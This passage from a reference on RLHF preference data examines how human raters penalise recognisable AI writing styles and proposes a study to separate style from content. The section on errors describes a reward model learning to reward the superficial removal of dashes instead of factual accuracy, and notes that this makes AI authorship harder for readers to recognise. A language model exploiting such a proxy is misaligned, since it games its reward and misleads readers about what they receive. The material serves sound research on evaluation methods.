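Repeating questions would not catch every style penalty. An annotator who rejects dashes every time would pass a consistency check perfectly, whether the reason was taste, suspicion or a wish to please the employer. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise this limit, and for such cases they turn to *measurement invariance*, the requirement that a measure should work in the same way for different groups of people. In symbols,

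$$P(\text{rating} \mid \text{quality}, \text{group}) = P(\text{rating} \mid \text{quality})$$

For a given level of the quality being measured, ratings should not depend on the rater's group. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Even if each rater is consistent, the average of their ratings does not measure any single quality.

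Invariance can fail in the same way between raters who recognise AI writing and raters who don't. In the bread example, both groups may agree about the chemistry of starch and still choose the dashed answer at different rates. A panel's average then depends on the proportion of each group. Invariance can also fail within one group over time, if its members learn to recognise the style between evaluations.

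Psychologists test for this by looking for *differential item functioning*, where people who match on everything else still respond differently to a particular question. A developer could group annotators who made the same choices between unmarked answers, then compare their choices between marked and unmarked ones. If they disagreed on these, the signature would be the likely reason.

One objection is that a better statistical model could account for all this, for instance by giving each annotator a personal $\delta$. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but reply that different types of response need different treatment. I find this convincing for a style penalty. From a personal $\delta$, a developer would learn that one annotator takes 1.05 off a marked text and another takes nothing off, but would still have to decide whether to remove that penalty from the ratings or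 train on it.

### When the penalty is an error

A style penalty is an error in ratings of accuracy, however many raters apply it. Cue inference can improve a single judgment when a style goes with mistakes, but even a good cue makes poor training data. Suppose a model uses dashes in 80% of its answers, and is wrong in 20% of the answers with dashes and 10% of those without. A rater with no other information is right to prefer the answers without dashes. A reward model trained on those choices then rewards the language model for dropping dashes, which is much easier than getting more facts right. If the content doesn't change, 18% of the answers are still wrong after training, but every answer now has the style that used to go with a 10% error rate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* opens with the economist Charles Goodhart's version of this problem, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse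 once people use it for control. When raters judge accuracy, developers would do better to give them a fact-check or the means to do one, and to disregard any penalty that remains.

Helpfulness depends on what the user wants to do with the text. If someone only wants to know where to keep a loaf of bread, it doesn't matter that the answer has two dashes, so the dashes should barely affect its rating. But an employer who reads a job application may recognise the AI style and reject the applicant. Even a rater with no objection to AI can therefore be right to mark down a recognisable draft as less useful, because the rater is predicting the source penalty that other people will apply. Raters should judge lists and headings by use too, since they help a reader find a step in a set of instructions but get in the way in a letter of condolence.

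A demand response, in which raters give the score they think the company wants, is an error in either kind of rating unless the guidelines asked for it, because the company then mistakes the raters' guess about its opinion for the opinion of users.

The case for letting a reward model learn the penalty is strongest for prose that people read every day, such as reports, emails and explanations. If a phrase irritates readers regardless of who wrote it, a model that avoids it serves them better. But tastes differ, as they did between Zamaraeva and colleagues' two annotators. A single penalty could suit few readers, and a setting that lets people choose, as ChatGPT users can when they tell it to avoid em dashes, may work better than a reward model trained on average preferences.

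A source penalty can be just as sincere, but a developer can't satisfy the preference behind it by removing markers. A reader who wants stories by people does not want a model's story without dashes. Training on that reader's ratings would make the model's authorship harder to recognise, so the scores would rise while the reader got less of what they had asked for. An honest label or a human author would respect the preference, but a reward model that has learned only to penalise dashes can't provide either.

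## A study that could separate style from content

Before developers can decide whether to train on a style penalty, they need to know how large it is and which of the four reasons causes it. Milička and colleagues taught readers to recognise AI-generated text but never asked which text they preferred. Most other studies measured preferences without controlling who could recognise AI-generated text. The design below is this reference's own proposal. It controls who can recognise AI-generated text and measures their preferences, which researchers have so far done separately.

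### Two kinds of content, two styles and two groups of raters

The study would test every combination of three factors: whether an answer is sound or contains planted errors, whether it has a stylistic signature, and whether its rater has learned to recognise AI-generated text or done an unrelated task.

The study could use 80 everyday factual questions with four answers each. For a question about bread, two answers would correctly say that bread goes stale fastest at fridge temperature, one using dashes and "rather than" and the other using neither. The other two would wrongly say that it goes stale slowest there and recommend the fridge, again with one in each style.

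Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, show how to plant the errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions. Some answers were meant to be correct, some to contain minor errors such as invented names, and some to contain major errors such as advice to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day. They then checked every answer by hand, because GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors they had asked for. Even major errors barely affected the judgments of MTurk workers. Elo ratings based on those judgments imply that a correct answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for expert annotators. Researchers would therefore have to test the errors on ordinary raters first and keep those that the raters sometimes notice.

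Changing the style without changing the content is harder. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used instructions hidden from raters to vary how assertive models sounded. Telling models to sound cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. So people who aren't rating the answers should check that each marked answer and its plain version make the same claims. If an edit removes a clause, neutral wording should replace it, as in the minimal pairs for "rather than". The two versions should also be equally long, because length affects ratings. A model should make all the edits, and people should only accept or reject them, so that researchers can later say truthfully that AI wrote everything.

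One group trains by the method of Milička and colleagues, guessing which text in each pair a human wrote and then seeing the answer. The other group reads the same pairs but guesses which text has more words, then sees the answer to that. Both groups will have read the same AI-generated text, but only the first will have learned to identify it. Participants should do the rating some days later, as a separate job, so that they don't guess the purpose of the training.

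Each rater scores 20 answers from 1 to 7 and sees only one version of each, because seeing the marked and plain versions together would make the study's purpose easy to guess. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that the share of a category in a sample can affect how readily annotators apply it, so half of the answers should be marked in both groups. After the last rating, raters guess whether a person or an AI wrote some new texts, which shows whether the training worked.

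### The change in the gap

The quantity of interest is the change that training causes in the rating gap between plain and marked versions of the same content. If $\bar{Y}$ is an average rating,

$$D = (\bar{Y}_{\text{plain}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{marked}})_{\text{trained}} - (\bar{Y}_{\text{plain}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{marked}})_{\text{untrained}}$$

A positive $D$ means that learning to recognise AI-generated text made raters mark the signature down. Here is an example with invented ratings:

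| Raters | Content | Plain | Marked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Sound | 5.2 | 5.3 | −0.1 |
| Untrained | With errors | 4.6 | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| Trained | Sound | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Trained | With errors | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

The average gap is 0.4 among trained raters and −0.1 among untrained ones, so $D$ is 0.5. A study of trained raters alone would have found a gap of only 0.4. Comparing the two groups' overall averages (4.80 and 4.95) would have been even more misleading, because the trained raters also scored plain answers a little higher.

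The planted errors show how the penalty affects raters' judgment of content. In the example, $D$ is 0.4 for sound answers and 0.6 for flawed ones. Trained raters took off 0.6 points for errors in plain answers but 0.8 for the same errors in marked answers. They may have searched the marked answers more carefully, or forgiven mistakes in the plain ones because they seemed human. If $D$ were zero for sound answers and positive for flawed ones, the training would have done little harm, because raters would be using style to decide where to look for errors and then finding real ones.

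### How many raters

The number of raters needed depends on how much the gap varies between raters. A rough figure comes from the reanalysis of Porter and Machery's poetry experiment in *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). The 230 readers who weren't told who wrote the poems each rated ten and guessed whether each was by a human or an AI. They rated the poems they took for human 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 for a single reader's gap (0.08 × √230). Raters who score 20 answers each should vary less, so 1.2 is a cautious choice.

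For an 80% chance of detecting $D$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{D^2} \approx \frac{22.6}{D^2}$$

raters, where $\sigma$ is that standard deviation. A $D$ of 0.5 would take about 90 raters per group.

The likely size of $D$ depends on the training. Suppose raters deduct 0.81 points, the penalty from author labels in the poetry experiment, whenever they suspect AI, and that they identify marked answers as AI and plain ones as human in a share $c$ of cases. Training then changes the gap by twice the penalty times the increase in $c$. In Milička and colleagues' study, readers who got feedback on seventeen pairs ended up about ten percentage points ahead of the others. A gain of that size would produce a $D$ of only 0.16, and the study would need more than 900 raters per group. Training that took raters from 55% to 90% would produce a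 $D$ of 0.57 and require only about 70 per group, so longer training is a better use of money than more raters.

The penalty for factual answers may well be smaller than for poems credited to famous poets. If it were half as large, the longer training would produce a $D$ of about 0.28, and 300 raters per group would be a sensible start. Showing that the penalty differs between sound and flawed answers would take more raters, and detecting the difference of 0.2 in the example could take over 2,000 per group. The study also needs about 80 questions, because more raters can't make up for too few questions, as Juzek and Ward's 30 pairs of texts showed.

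### Teaching a false marker, and three other additions

A positive $D$ would show that learning to recognise AI-generated text changes ratings, but not why. Four more arms, each with its own raters, would help separate the explanations.

In the false-marker arm, researchers teach raters that AI writes numbers as digits ("2 or 3 days") while people write them as words. This isn't true in general, so the researchers edit the training texts to fit the rule. The raters then score answers with digits and answers with words. They have no history of being annoyed by digits, so lower scores for digits are more likely to reflect a source penalty or cue inference than feature dislike. Drawing attention to digits might itself make them irritating, so a comparison group should learn that digits are the house style of a particular news agency. Researchers would have to tell both groups the truth afterwards.

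In another arm, researchers tell trained and untrained raters, truthfully, that AI wrote every answer. This should remove any source penalty from the gap, while a dislike of dashes can still affect it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) used a simpler method. Participants rated a text, learned that AI had written or edited a given percentage of it, and rated it again. But people who rate the same text before and after a disclosure can tell what the researchers are interested in, a problem that separate groups avoid. Researchers should also check that raters believed the statement, since plain answers may seem too human to be AI-written.

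The third addition is de Quidt and colleagues' bounding method. Some raters read that the researchers expect lower scores for answers that sound like AI, and others read that the researchers expect higher scores. If the gap hardly differs between the two groups, a demand response is unlikely to explain much of $D$, unless the raters already had firm ideas about what their employer wants.

In the last arm, raters earn a bonus whenever their score is close to an expert's score for content alone. Raters who mark an answer down for its source or for an irritating phrase therefore risk losing the bonus. The bonus doesn't discourage cue inference, because a rater who thinks dashes go with mistakes will expect the expert to have found mistakes. Giving some of these raters a trusted fact-check should remove most of the remaining effect.

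| Explanation | False marker taught | All answers said to be by AI | Expected result stated | Bonus for matching the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source penalty | Digits lose points | $D$ disappears | Little change | $D$ shrinks |
| Feature dislike | Digits lose nothing | $D$ remains | Little change | $D$ shrinks |
| Cue inference | Digits lose points | $D$ disappears if raters distrust AI, remains if they distrust the style itself | Little change | $D$ remains or grows |
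| Demand response | Digits lose points if raters think that is wanted | Depends on what raters think is wanted | Gap follows the statement | $D$ shrinks |

Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose $D$ is 0.5 in the main experiment, 0.2 when raters know that AI wrote everything, and 0.45 with the bonus, and that the two opposite statements hardly change the gap. About three fifths of the effect would then depend on raters believing that some answers were human. Since the bonus barely reduced the effect, raters were probably treating AI authorship as a sign of mistakes rather than penalising it for its own sake. The remaining 0.2 could come from feature dislike or from distrust of the style itself.

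Detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 would take about 500 raters in each group. The main experiment and the four arms have 12 groups in total, excluding the fact-check, so they would need about 6,000 raters. It would make sense to run the two main groups first and add the arms only if $D$ is clearly above zero.

Even the full study would probably underestimate feature dislike, because it can't develop in a few hours of training. Experienced annotators could score the same answers as an extra group, but researchers can't randomly assign people to spend a year reading chatbot output.

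### Checks that an evaluation team can run now

Few evaluation teams have the resources for any of this, but there are simpler checks. The simplest is to ask raters, after they finish rating, which texts they thought AI had written. If their guesses are unrelated to their scores, a large source penalty is unlikely.

If the two are related, the team has learned much less. In the poetry data, the gap of 0.89 points is about as large as the effect of the labels, but it may not be a source penalty. As with the Czech stanzas, liking a poem may have led readers to guess that a person wrote it. Chen and colleagues found the same link between liking and guesses in a much larger test, in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether people or AI had made 50 pictures. Readers were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked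 to everyone and how often they answered "human". The link was strongest among those with the lowest opinion of AI art (24.8 points), as one would expect from a source penalty. But it was still 16.6 points among those with the highest opinion, who presumably had less reason to penalise AI.

*Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) likewise found that ratings of haiku were more closely related to who readers believed had written them than to who actually had. Changing the order of the questions doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 65 people in which the link between ratings of images and guesses about their source was the same whichever question came first.

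Teams can also give new and experienced raters the same items and repeat those items every few months. A few pairs that differ only in a known marker would be enough to show whether raters turn against it as they gain experience. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items can reveal problems in preference data.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. Between rounds, they used the first ratings to improve how their system selected ideas. The newly selected ideas appeared to score higher, but adjusting for the change in the repeated idea's scores removed the gain.

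The repeated idea also shows how noisy single ratings are. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). A single researcher's score would have had to move by about 4.4 points for Zhang and colleagues to be confident the change was real. Repeated items can therefore reveal a shift in a whole panel, but seldom in one annotator. They also can't show that recognition caused the shift, because experienced raters are the ones who chose to stay and whom the employer kept, and they may also be tired. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes audits for distortions that arise when a rater's state changes during the work.

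A third check is to rewrite the human and AI texts in one style before anyone rates them. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) did this to compare research proposals by people and by AI. A language model put all the proposals into the same style and format, and one of the researchers checked by hand that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, expert judges told the two kinds apart only 50% of the time, which is chance. A team could have people rate both the original and the rewritten texts, and treat any change in AI's lead as a rough measure of what style contributes.

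That measure includes good style as well as recognisable style, so the check suits research ideas or factual answers better than stories. Rewriting can also remove content. The stricter of two prompts in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) turns a reviewer's request for ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system at a time) into a statement that the reviewed paper has none, which loses the reviewer's advice.

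Rewriting a text also does not guarantee anonymity. *ECHO* (2026) tested software that links anonymous peer reviews to submissions. Heavy rewriting removed more than half of the information the software got from style, but almost none of what it got from content. After rewriting, the software still ranked the right match in its top ten 49.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% before rewriting and 5.3% by chance. An author's choice of what to discuss can identify them even after the wording has changed, and the same may be true of AI.

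Finally, teams can collect separate scores for content and style, but ordinary raters find it hard to keep the two apart. When Wu and Aji asked MTurk workers to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, the workers gave short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy rating (955) as short correct answers (963). In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a confident style led crowdworkers to miss more factual errors. They reported errors in 2.2% of the answers written to sound assertive, while the researchers found them in 24.6% of those they checked themselves. For cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

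The two scores should at least come from different people. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Content raters also need enough time and expertise. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the crowdworkers who looked for errors in summaries passed the attention checks, and experts found no error in slightly over half of a sample of the passages marked as wrong. A few fact-checkers with access to sources would be more useful here than a large crowd.
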